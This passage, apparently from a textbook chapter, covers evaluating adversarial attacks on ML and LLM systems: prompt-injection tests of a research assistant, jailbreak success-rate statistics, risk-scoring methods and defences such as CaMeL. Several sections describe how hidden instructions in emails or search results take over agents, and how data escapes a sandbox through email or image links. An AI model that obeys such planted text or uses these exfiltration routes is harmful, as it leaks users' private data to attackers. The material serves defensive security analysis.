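The designer can measure a system built on a language model in more places. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested an open-source research assistant made by NVIDIA. The assistant searches a collection of documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and writes a final report.

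The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, defined 22 threat scenarios. Eight involved direct attacks, which came from the user, who might ask for a report on making methamphetamine. The other 14 involved indirect attacks, which used hostile text in the search results, for example to plant a phishing link in the report. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and each attack ran five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. The researchers scored every run from 0 to 1 after the summary, after the refinement and after the final report. In one scenario, the attacker wanted the report to contain a link carrying the user's email address. A report with the complete link scored 1, and one with the link but no address scored 0.5.

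| Average score | After the first summary | After the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Indirect attacks | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The later stages removed more than half of the effect of hostile search results, perhaps because refining a report tends to cut irrelevant material. They did not protect against a user whose harmful request was the subject of the report. Ghosh and colleagues say that the workflow amplified direct attacks, but the rise is only 0.02. A language model judged many of the runs, and its average score on 99 final reports differed from the average of the human labels by 0.03.

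They also say the two later stages reduced the risk from indirect attacks by 68 and 65 per cent. Reductions of that size would have left a score of about 0.04. The published averages make sense if the stages instead reduced the score *to* 68 and then 65 per cent of its previous value, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17.

At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some with very low average scores. Ghosh and colleagues then told the final stage not to include unrelated links or phrases, and repeated the tests on a few scenarios where the assistant had been consistently vulnerable. The average score fell by about half, but in every one of these scenarios some attack still achieved the full score of 1. The lower average is therefore much more reassuring if an attacker has only one try than if she can keep trying. Running each attack five times may also miss some successes,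 since an attack that works 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing in all five runs.

Ghosh and colleagues put the hostile text in the search results instead of waiting for the assistant to find a poisoned document. This let them test the later stages separately, but like the perfect fakes, it assumes that the attacker has already overcome an obstacle. If the assistant retrieved her document in only one search out of ten, her average score would be about 0.02 instead of 0.17. The assistant's tools could only search, so the study could not cover misuse of more powerful tools. It also did not measure whether the added instruction made the reports less useful.

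The three measurements follow an attack through the workflow, so they don't form a security evaluation curve. The designer could plot one from the same runs by counting how many scenarios had succeeded after 1, 5, 20 and 105 attempts.

### Why one success rate is not enough

Studies of language models often report an attack success rate and leave out the curve. For the original spam filter, that rate would be 12 per cent with one changed word and 69 per cent with two. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell how close the filter is to failing.

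The number of attempts can change the rate just as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate usually counts the goals an attacker achieved, not the attempts that worked, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. One study reported 0.89 for its own jailbreak and 0.31 for a rival method. Its own method had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the rival had one. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 is:

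1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, using the same requests and model, had reported success rates of 88 per cent for the best jailbreak and less than 60 per cent for most of the others. A different judge scored that comparison, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least beat repeating the request without one.

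The number of attempts is therefore also a measure of attack strength, and attack success can be plotted against it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. With one attempt per request, a language model trained to write attacks succeeded more often than random changes to letters and capitals. By 15 attempts the random changes were more successful, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests, compared with 75 per cent for the trained attacker.

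Such a reversal can happen when one method works reliably but only on some requests. Suppose method P always works on 40 per cent of requests and never on the rest, while method Q has a 5 per cent chance of working on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, P succeeds on 40 per cent of requests and Q on 5 per cent. With 15 attempts, P still succeeds on 40 per cent, but Q succeeds on 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent.

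Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, and extrapolating from 100 is risky. If an attack on one request fails 100 times, the obvious estimate of its success rate is zero, however many more attempts the attacker makes. But an attack with a 0.5 per cent success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, and would almost certainly succeed within 1,000. Feng and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across all the requests, using a standard family of curves called beta distributions. From this they derive a rule for the share of requests that will still be unbroken after *N* attempts:

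unbroken after *N* ≈ (unbroken after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*b*

The exponent *b* comes from the fitted distribution and is small when many requests are very hard to break. If 30 per cent of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and *b* is 0.3, the forecast share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 0.3 × 0.1^0.3, or about 15 per cent. In tests, forecasts from 100 attempts differed from the measured rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. Each fit applies only to a particular combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which would not hold for an attacker who learns from her failures.

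Counting an attack as successful if any repeat succeeds favours erratic attacks. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter count, which requires every repeat to succeed. An attack that works half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs and a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. One success is enough for an attacker who wants one set of dangerous instructions, but someone attacking the hypothetical email assistant may get only one attempt before the user notices, so the success rate per attempt is the relevant measure in that case.

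The judge also introduces errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task found 97 per cent of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general language models used as judges found between 6 and 65 per cent of the harmful replies. The measured success rate for the same replies could therefore be very low or high, depending on the judge.

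Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a study can expect to report:

reported rate = (share of harmful replies flagged) × (true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − true rate)

In their example, half of the replies from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. The reported rates of harmful replies are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge flags 76 per cent of the harmful and 16 per cent of the harmless replies from the first system, but 90 and 30 per cent from the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so researchers need to check the judge separately on each system.

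The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is that a false alarm will be counted as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, then by the same calculation as before, 392 harmless replies to a request have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one false "success". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack that made many attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper advises testers to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

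Even with a perfect judge, a test can mislead if it uses the wrong requests. The 160 "harmful" requests in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered seven borderline. They judged that answering one of the others would clearly violate OpenAI's policy and answering the remaining two clearly would not. If a model answers those two, the attack success rate rises even though the model has done nothing its developer forbids.

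## From a damaged model to a risk: likelihood, harm and cost

An attack success rate measures how often an attack reaches its technical goal. Before a company spends money to stop the attack, it also needs to know how often attackers will try it and how much harm a successful attack would do. For example, a filter that misses most altered spam is a serious problem if the emails lead to bank fraud, but only a nuisance if they advertise pills.

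### Four meanings of "impact"

Writers on security use "impact" for several things that can come apart:

| Meaning | Car that reads traffic signs | Hypothetical email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong output | The model misses a stop sign in a camera frame | The model drafts a reply containing a confidential account number |
| A failure of the surrounding system | The car doesn't slow down at the junction | The assistant sends the reply to the attacker |
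| Harm to people or a business | The car injures a cyclist | A thief empties the account |
| Risk | How likely such an injury is, combined with how bad it would be | How likely such a theft is, combined with the money lost |

The security evaluation curves in the previous section mostly measure wrong outputs. The staged method's third premise is that harm rises and falls with these measurements, but this premise can fail at any step between a wrong output and harm.

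*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall success rates were much lower than expected, probably because commercial systems commonly store signs they have already detected.

Suppose a car films a stop sign in 20 frames as it approaches, and stores the sign once its model detects it in any of them. If a sticker hides the sign in 90 per cent of frames, and the frames are independent, it hides the sign in all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). Storing detections also helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign. If the model detects the fake in 10 per cent of frames, again independently, it will detect it at least once, and store it, about 88 per cent of the time. A designer who knew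 only the rates per frame would wrongly rank the sticker as more likely to succeed than the fake sign.

### Expected loss

The simplest way to combine likelihood and harm is to calculate the expected yearly loss:

expected loss = (tries per year) × (success rate) × (cost of each success)

Suppose one attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, someone tries it once a year, and each success costs 50,000 dollars. The expected loss is 1 × 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000 dollars a year. Another attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time and each success costs 20 dollars, but attackers try it 120,000 times a year. Its expected loss is 120,000 × 0.05 × 20 = 120,000 dollars a year. Ranking the attacks by success rate or by cost per success would put the first on top, although the second causes more than twice the expected loss.

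The number of tries is usually the hardest figure to find, but in this example the company doesn't need to know it exactly. Each try of the second attack costs the company 1 dollar on average, so the second attack costs more than the first if attackers try it more than 45,000 times a year.

An attack with a low success rate can also be a serious risk if the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try has a 5 per cent chance of working, 50 independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. But tries may not be independent. An attacker can improve her chances by learning from failures, and a defender who notices the first attempts can block the rest. Tries against the same target may also all succeed or all fail. If the attack always works on one email assistant in 20 and never on the others, 50 tries against a single assistant still have only a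 5 per cent chance of success. The attacker would have to try 50 different assistants to reach 92 per cent.

Shared causes also change how much the loss varies from year to year. If the 120,000 tries are independent, the yearly loss will nearly always fall between 117,000 and 123,000 dollars. If they all depend on one weakness that is present in one year out of 20, the company loses nothing in 19 years and 2.4 million dollars in the other. The average is still 120,000 dollars a year, but a company that set aside only that amount could not cover the loss in the bad year.

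Analysts outside machine learning already work this way. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, recommends a method similar to Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which treats risk as the frequency of losses combined with their probable size. The analyst gives a range for each, simulates many possible years and calculates, for instance, the reserve that would cover the losses in 95 per cent of them. Huwyler concedes that ordinary vulnerability databases don't record how often AI systems fail in ways such as inventing facts, which makes frequencies hard to estimate. The following three methods use scores instead of dollar amounts, partly because of this lack of data.

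### Expert rankings and attack graphs

Bitton and colleagues designed their method for company networks, where an attacker can combine an ordinary break-in with an attack on a model. They first asked eight experts to compare attack attributes in pairs. For example, the experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data similar to the training data or to manipulate a sensor's input, and by how much.

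A standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, turns such comparisons into weights. If an expert considers A three times as hard to obtain as B, and B twice as hard as C, the weights are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. If she also says that A is only twice as hard to obtain as C, her answers are inconsistent. The procedure measures this inconsistency, and experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. Bitton and colleagues averaged the weights and used them to give each attack a severity score. Evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions scored among the highest because it requires so little of the attacker. Poisoning scored low despite the damage it can do, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

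The second part of the method is an attack graph, which shows every route an attacker could take to her goal under the known rules. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a program that draws such graphs from facts about a network. One of MulVAL's rules is that an attacker can run code on a server if she can reach it and its software has a suitable flaw. The extension adds rules for attacks on models and facts about which data train which model. If a step needs several conditions, the program multiplies their likelihoods. If any of several routes will do, it calculates the chance that at least one works.

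Their example is a company that retrains its model every hour on data from an internal store. The graph contains two routes to making the model misclassify an input:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Pose as a client, send queries, search for an input that the model gets wrong | Break into the web server, use it to reach the data store, exploit a flaw there to alter the training data |
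| Likelihood | 0.61 | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 ≈ 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Bitton and colleagues conclude that the company should deal with the evasion route first. Poisoning would do more damage, but it requires two break-ins first. An assessment of the model alone would have missed the web server.

The ranking depends on how attack performance is converted to likelihood, which the paper states in two different ways. The example sensibly gives an attack with "low" performance a likelihood of 0.35, but the printed formula reverses the scale, giving 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high. If the poisoning step gets 0.71, that route's risk becomes 0.20, the same as the other route's. The formula is probably a misprint, but the tie shows how much the advice depends on a single grade.

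### FRAME

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) describe a method for system owners who know little about attacks on machine learning. The method runs automatically once the owner has picked an attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answered a questionnaire about the system, what this attacker can do to it, and how severe each kind of violation would be.

For each attack on its list, the program multiplies the owner's scores for everything the attack requires, such as access to the training data. This gives the attack's feasibility. The program takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on the list scores 1 and the hardest 0. It then looks up success rates for similar attacks in a collection that a language model extracted from published papers. If no paper matches the system exactly, the program relaxes the criteria step by step and gives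 looser matches less weight. It makes separate calculations for attacks on digital inputs and on physical objects:

digital likelihood = (rescaled feasibility) × (published success rate)

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

risk score = 10 × (overall likelihood) × (impact), up to a maximum of 10

Suppose three attacks have digital feasibilities of 0.8, 0.08 and 0.008. The second lies halfway between the others on the logarithmic scale, so its scaled feasibility is 0.5. Multiplying this by its published success rate of 60 per cent gives a digital likelihood of 0.3. If its physical likelihood is 0.1, its overall likelihood is 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.37.

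The attack would cause two kinds of violation, which the owner rates 0.8 and 0.5 for severity. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the violations, but their printed formula multiplies together the values of (1 − severity) for each violation, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and falls as severity rises. They presumably meant to subtract this product from 1. The impact is then 0.9 and the risk score is 3.3, rather than the 0.4 that the printed formula would give.

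The rescaling also makes an attack's risk score depend on the other attacks. If the company makes the third attack ten times harder, its feasibility falls to 0.0008. The second attack then lies two-thirds of the way up the scale, and its risk score rises from 3.3 to 4.1, although nothing about it has changed. The rescaled feasibility is a position relative to the other attacks, so it can't serve as a probability.

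Shapira and colleagues validated FRAME on six real systems. Two rank products or images in an online shop, one scores customers' reviews, one detects malicious email, one steers mobile network traffic and one directs a satellite's beams. For the review scorer, the highest-ranked attack, with a score of 5.984, was a seller or buyer using trial and error to find reviews that get a good position. Attacks that slow the system down scored below 3. The developers agreed with this order because users would soon notice delays but might not notice a manipulated ranking.

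Three experts gave FRAME's accuracy an average of 9 out of 10 across the six systems. They discussed each case and gave a joint rating after seeing FRAME's output, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have ranked the attacks the same way on their own. The developers who confirmed the top threats had also supplied the severity ratings behind them. A stronger test would have the experts rank the attacks separately before seeing FRAME's output, then compare their rankings with FRAME's. Even in this test, one attack in the product ranker's top five received only 2 out of 10 for relevance, though FRAME had also given it a low score.

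### MATRA

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) start from the harm and work back to the attack. The team maps the system's data flows, lists its assets and asks the owner to rate the harm if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. For each serious harm, the team then draws an attack tree with the harm at the root. Below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for each objective, then the specific routes through the system.

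To rate a route, the team compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, then adjusts for existing defences. An objective gets the rating of its easiest route, since the attacker can choose which route to take. The harm occurs only if the attacker achieves every objective, so its likelihood is that of the hardest one. The team then uses a table to combine this likelihood with the impact into a risk from 1 to 9.

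In the case study, a developer runs an online booking service and uses the agent OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent can run commands on his computer, query the customer database and answer customers' emails. A malicious customer with little technical skill sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. To steal other customers' records, she has to take control of the model's behaviour and get the data out.

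| Defences | Taking control | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| The sandbox, a list of approved email recipients, and removal of links that carry data | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox stops the agent from uploading the records with a command, but not from emailing them, because the email tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put the records in the web address of an image in its message to the developer, and the messaging app sends them out when it fetches the image. The risk falls only when defences cover these routes too. With or without these defences, an attacker is still likely to take control of the agent, because it has to read customers' emails to do its job.

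MATRA also covers harm without an attacker. The developer might ask the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent might write a database command that omits the word "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings as well. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk at 6, and at 3 if the agent can only read the database. (It could then no longer cancel the unpaid bookings either.)

Choosing the easiest route and the hardest objective is simple, but it can underestimate or overestimate the likelihood of a successful attack. If an attacker has five independent routes that each work 30 per cent of the time, at least one works about 83 per cent of the time, but the rule gives 30 per cent. The rule overestimates the likelihood when an attacker needs two independent objectives. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it gives 50 per cent, although she achieves both only 25 per cent of the time.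 Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and suggest also looking at all the feasible routes.

### Whether assessors agree

All three methods rely on human judgement. Bitton and colleagues measured agreement among their eight experts with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.75, which counts as strong agreement. However, the experts ranked general attributes rather than each assessing the same network, which would also have required them to decide which routes exist and how well each attack would work.

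The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual scale for the severity of software flaws, and Bitton and colleagues take their likelihoods for ordinary break-ins from it. Different evaluators are supposed to give the same flaw the same score. In the survey behind *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85 per cent of the evaluators found the system inconsistent, though 80 per cent still considered it useful.

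Van hamme and colleagues use coarse scales and record every rating so that others can check it. This makes disagreements easier to find, but the paper doesn't report whether two teams would draw the same tree.

### Whether published success rates carry over

FRAME assumes that success rates from papers are a fair guide to how attacks will perform on a different system. The evidence from traffic signs is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to the model's internals. The later tests on commercial systems found that such success did not generalise. An attack with a published success rate of 100 per cent could therefore have no effect on a company's own product, and the company would have to test the product to find out.

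Averaging rates from several papers doesn't solve this. The rates that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised came from studies with different numbers of attempts, and an average of such rates has no clear meaning. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which would push the average up. Automatic extraction adds errors too. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of their extracted records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8.

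FRAME also miscalculates the effect of a defence. After adversarial training, the program multiplies the old risk score by the attack's new success rate, but the old score already includes the old rate. If the training halves an attack's success rate from 60 to 30 per cent, a score of 6 should fall to 3, but FRAME lowers it to 1.8.

### Whether the scores can be multiplied

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only rank. An impact of 3 is worse than an impact of 1, but not necessarily three times as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with risk matrices, including arithmetic on such numbers.

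In MATRA's table, moderate likelihood and moderate impact give a risk of 2 × 2 = 4, while low likelihood and high impact give 1 × 3 = 3. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 5 would keep them in the same order but raise the second risk to 5, so it would rank above the first even though the attacks are the same.

Krisper also describes range compression, in which very different risks end up in the same category. Eight of the nine harms in the OpenClaw study have a high impact, so the scale can't distinguish a password leak from a day without bookings. A matrix can also reverse the true order of two risks, which Krisper calls risk inversion. An assessor would probably rate the invented attack that costs 50,000 dollars high for both likelihood and impact, which gives 9. The attack that costs 20 dollars has a larger expected loss, but it would get at most 3, even with a high likelihood, because its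 impact is low. The scoring matrix in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's STRIDE-AI multiplies ordinal scores in the same way.

A score isn't quantitative just because it is written as a decimal. In the example from Bitton and colleagues, the evasion route gets an impact of 0.33 for tampering, and the poisoning route gets 0.66 for tampering and denial of service. These numbers would have been the same whether the model recommended films or approved loans. The product of 0.20 isn't a sum of money or a probability, so the evasion route isn't necessarily twice as risky as the poisoning route.

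Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, but some comparisons are valid on an ordinal scale. In the OpenClaw case, the added defences lower the likelihood of theft and leave its impact unchanged, so the risk falls whatever numbers the team chooses. However, the team can't conclude that the risk has fallen by two-thirds, or that the remaining score of 3 is as serious as a 3 for some other harm.

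### Whether anyone has checked the scores against later losses

None of the three papers compares its scores with later losses. Bitton and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simplified, deliberately vulnerable network, Shapira and colleagues rely on opinions, and Van hamme and colleagues model a deployment without attacking it. Huwyler sorted 133 reported AI incidents from 2025 into his categories, and all of them fit. This tests whether the categories are broad enough, but not whether anyone can use them to forecast a loss.

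Probabilities would, in principle, be easy to check. If assessors give 100 different events a 10 per cent chance of happening within a year, about ten should happen. FRAME's and MATRA's scores aren't probabilities, but researchers could still see whether attacks with higher scores later cost more. They would need many companies willing to report their losses, and would still miss the attacks that nobody noticed. They would also have to record what each company repaired in the meantime, because a company that trusts its scores will fix the worst risks first, and an attack with a correctly high score may then cause no loss.

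## Choosing countermeasures and testing them again

Once a designer knows which attacks do the most harm, she can usually tell from her measurements where to start looking for a countermeasure. Filter A in the earlier simulation failed after two changes because most of its score came from the word "free". The obvious repair is to spread the weight over more words, as filter B does.

She then has to work out a new attack on the repaired filter. Suppose she only repeats the three changes that worked best against filter A: disguising "free", disguising "winner" and inserting "meeting". Filter B gives the altered email a score of 4.0 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.3 and still catches it, so it seems to withstand three changes. But a spammer who knows B's weights would disguise "click" instead of inserting "meeting", and the email would get through with a score of −0.5.

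Each kind of countermeasure acts on a different part of the attacker model and has its own cost:

| Countermeasure | What it does to the attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Capability: changes within her limit do less damage | Computation, and more mistakes on ordinary inputs |
| More even weights | Capability: she has to change more features | Some ordinary accuracy |
| Filtering the training data | Capability: fewer of her samples reach training | Loss of unusual but genuine data |
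| Rejecting unusual inputs | Capability: fewer of her altered inputs get an answer | Rejected genuine inputs, which people may have to check |
| Limiting what queries reveal | Knowledge: she learns less from each query | Less information for honest users |
| Restricting an agent | Capability: her text can trigger fewer actions | Tasks that the agent can no longer complete |

### Adversarial training

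In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it, so that it learns from the altered inputs. In the notation of the earlier sections, they solve:

minimise over *w* the average, over all training samples (*x*, *y*), of: max *L*(*x′*, *y*, *w*), with *x′* chosen from Φ(*x*)

The maximum represents the attacker, who takes each input *x* with label *y* and picks the permitted version *x′* on which the model's loss *L* is highest. The minimum represents the designer, who picks the parameters *w* that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

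Suppose a detector flags a file if a single feature exceeds a threshold. Three harmless training files have the values 1, 2 and 3, and three malicious ones have 6, 7 and 9. Ordinary training might put the threshold at 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. If the attacker can lower the value of a malicious file by 2, the file with a value of 6 drops to 4 and escapes detection. Adversarial training would put the threshold between 3 and 4, which stops this attack, but the detector will then flag a harmless file with a value of 4. If the attacker can lower values by 4, the malicious files can have the values 2, 3 and 5, and every possible threshold makes at least two mistakes on the six files.

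Developers can't solve the problem exactly for a neural network, so they typically run a short gradient attack on each batch of training data and then adjust the parameters to fit the altered inputs. If the attack takes ten steps, and each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. Biggio and Roli compare the method to the retraining that Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004, and warn that retraining on simulated attacks doesn't formally guarantee robustness. A model trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only weak attacks.

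RobustBench, the public ranking of defended image classifiers, reports accuracy with and without an attack. In an older copy of the ranking on Nicholas Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, the top model dates from 2023. It classified 93.27 per cent of unaltered images correctly but only 71.07 per cent under attack, even though it was trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. Later entries may have done better. The ranking uses a standard set of attacks, but its maintainers invite people to submit stronger or adaptive ones, so a model's accuracy under attack can fall after publication.

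### More even weights

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage certain parameter values. For a linear classifier, the right penalty has the same effect as adversarial training and doesn't require simulating attacks, because a formula gives the worst-case attack.

Suppose the attacker can change the features by a total of at most ε (an L1 limit). Her best attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, which lowers the score by ε times that weight. The designer should therefore penalise the largest weight, which evens out the weights. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε (an L-infinity limit), the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. The designer should then penalise that sum, which tends to concentrate the weight on a few features. Biggio and Roli conclude that choosing a regulariser amounts to assuming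 a particular kind of attack.

The wrong assumption can make a system less secure. Two hypothetical detectors flag any file that scores above zero, and each gives a certain malicious file a score of 2:

| | Weights 3, 0 and 0 | Weights 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 2 | 2 |
| Score after lowering every feature by 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Score after lowering one feature by 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

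The detector with uneven weights withstands small changes to every feature but not a large change to one, and the detector with even weights does the opposite. Real attackers may not be limited to either kind of change. In the Android experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues, malware got past a detector with evened-out weights because each piece of transplanted code could change many features at once.

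More even weights can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, as they did in the invented spam filter. If attackers change two words in a share *q* of spam emails, the original filter catches 97 − 66*q* of every 100 spam emails, and the version with more even weights catches 94 − 15*q*. The new version catches more spam only if *q* is above 3/51, or about 6 per cent.

### Filtering the training data

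Biggio and Roli argue that poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect. The designer can therefore remove unusual samples before training, or use a learning method that they have little influence on.

In the filter that counts suspicious words, one poisoned email containing 20 of them raised the threshold from 3.5 to 5.4, and two of the attacker's four test spam emails got through. If the designer then discards any training email labelled "legitimate" that contains more than five suspicious words, an attacker who knows the rule will use exactly five. One such email raises the threshold only to 3.9, and the filter still catches all four spam emails. But four such emails raise it to 4.5 and one spam email gets through, so the rule makes the attack harder without preventing it.

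Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. If a filter removed 99 per cent of such documents, an attacker would have to publish 25,000 to get 250 past it. The filter would also discard some genuine documents, and because it flags unusual ones, it might remove most of the training text on a rare subject.

### Rejecting unusual inputs: the iCub robot

A classifier assigns a class to every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. The classes it assigns to such inputs are largely arbitrary, and an attacker can exploit this. The defence described earlier for the iCub humanoid robot rejects inputs that are too far from the training data.

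*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence for a robot that recognises objects. A ready-made neural network turns each camera picture into 4,096 features, and a small classifier uses these to name the object. The robot doesn't have the computing power to retrain the network, so Melis and colleagues put the defence in the classifier. Its score for each object falls as a picture's features get further from those of the object's training pictures. If no object scores above zero, the robot rejects the picture and can ask its human teacher for a label.

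Melis and colleagues compared this classifier with two that had no rejection rule, using 100 pictures of each object. With the rule, accuracy fell more slowly in most tests, and under the weakest attacks it was higher than on unaltered pictures. They think this happened because even slightly altered pictures landed in blind spots, where the robot rejected them.

The rule stopped working because larger changes moved the pictures out of the blind spots. A stricter rule, which made each object's score miss an additional 5 per cent of genuine pictures, improved security considerably, but the robot then recognised fewer unaltered pictures.

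The underlying weakness was in the network. Melis and colleagues altered pictures by an L2 distance of 10. Random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average, while changes of the same size chosen by an attack moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far. No rule in the small classifier can correct this, so they conclude that the network needs retraining.

The results may also overstate how well the rule works. The attack's published objective compares the scores of different objects but doesn't require the highest score to be above zero, so the search could end on pictures that the robot would reject. An attack designed to get past the rule might have succeeded with smaller changes.

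### Limiting what queries reveal

A designer can make it harder for an attacker to learn about a model by hiding its scores, adding noise to them or limiting the number of queries. A spammer attacking filter A needed seven queries to find the best two changes if she could see scores, and up to 21 if she could see only whether each email arrived. A limit of ten queries would therefore stop her only if she couldn't see scores and didn't open more accounts.

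Noise protects the filter less if the attacker can repeat a query. Suppose the filter adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The attacker can average the scores from 100 identical queries to reduce the noise to 0.1, which is small enough to estimate most of filter A's weights. The designer could give identical queries the same noise each time, but the attacker could then make trivial changes to the email to get new noise.

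These measures don't help against an attacker who already knows the model or can train a good surrogate without querying it. Biggio and Roli consider it an open question how far randomised answers prevent an attacker from building a surrogate. Hiding scores also withholds information from honest users, such as a doctor who may want to know whether a diagnostic model is 51 or 99 per cent confident.

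### Restricting what hostile text can do

An attacker can send any text to the hypothetical email assistant, so a defence that looks for hostile wording has to recognise wordings that nobody has seen before. Another approach is to assume that some hostile text will reach the model and to limit the actions that text can cause.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in CaMeL, published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

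Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send Anna the date of the next board meeting. The privileged model writes a program with three steps: find the latest email about the meeting, have the quarantined model extract the date, and send the result to Anna. If the email contains an instruction to forward confidential files to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but its output can only fill in the date in the message to Anna and can't add a step to the program.

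It can still change the data, for instance by giving Anna the wrong date. CaMeL therefore lets the designer also set security policies, which the interpreter checks before each action. One policy might forbid the assistant to send private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

Researchers often test such defences on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or making bank payments, and 629 security test cases. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a run of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on the banking tasks with and without policy checks. Their figures here are for the model GPT-5.2 and count only attack runs that finished:

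| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Banking, without policy checks (Garby and colleagues) | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Banking, with policy checks (Garby and colleagues) | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but left many tasks unfinished. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59 of 97 tasks. In the banking tests, the policy checks blocked one additional attack out of a few hundred but kept 14 of 48 tasks from being completed.

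Much of the protection came from writing the program in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. In the one successful attack in the table, the user's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, so the attacker could choose the program's actions, which CaMeL is supposed to prevent.

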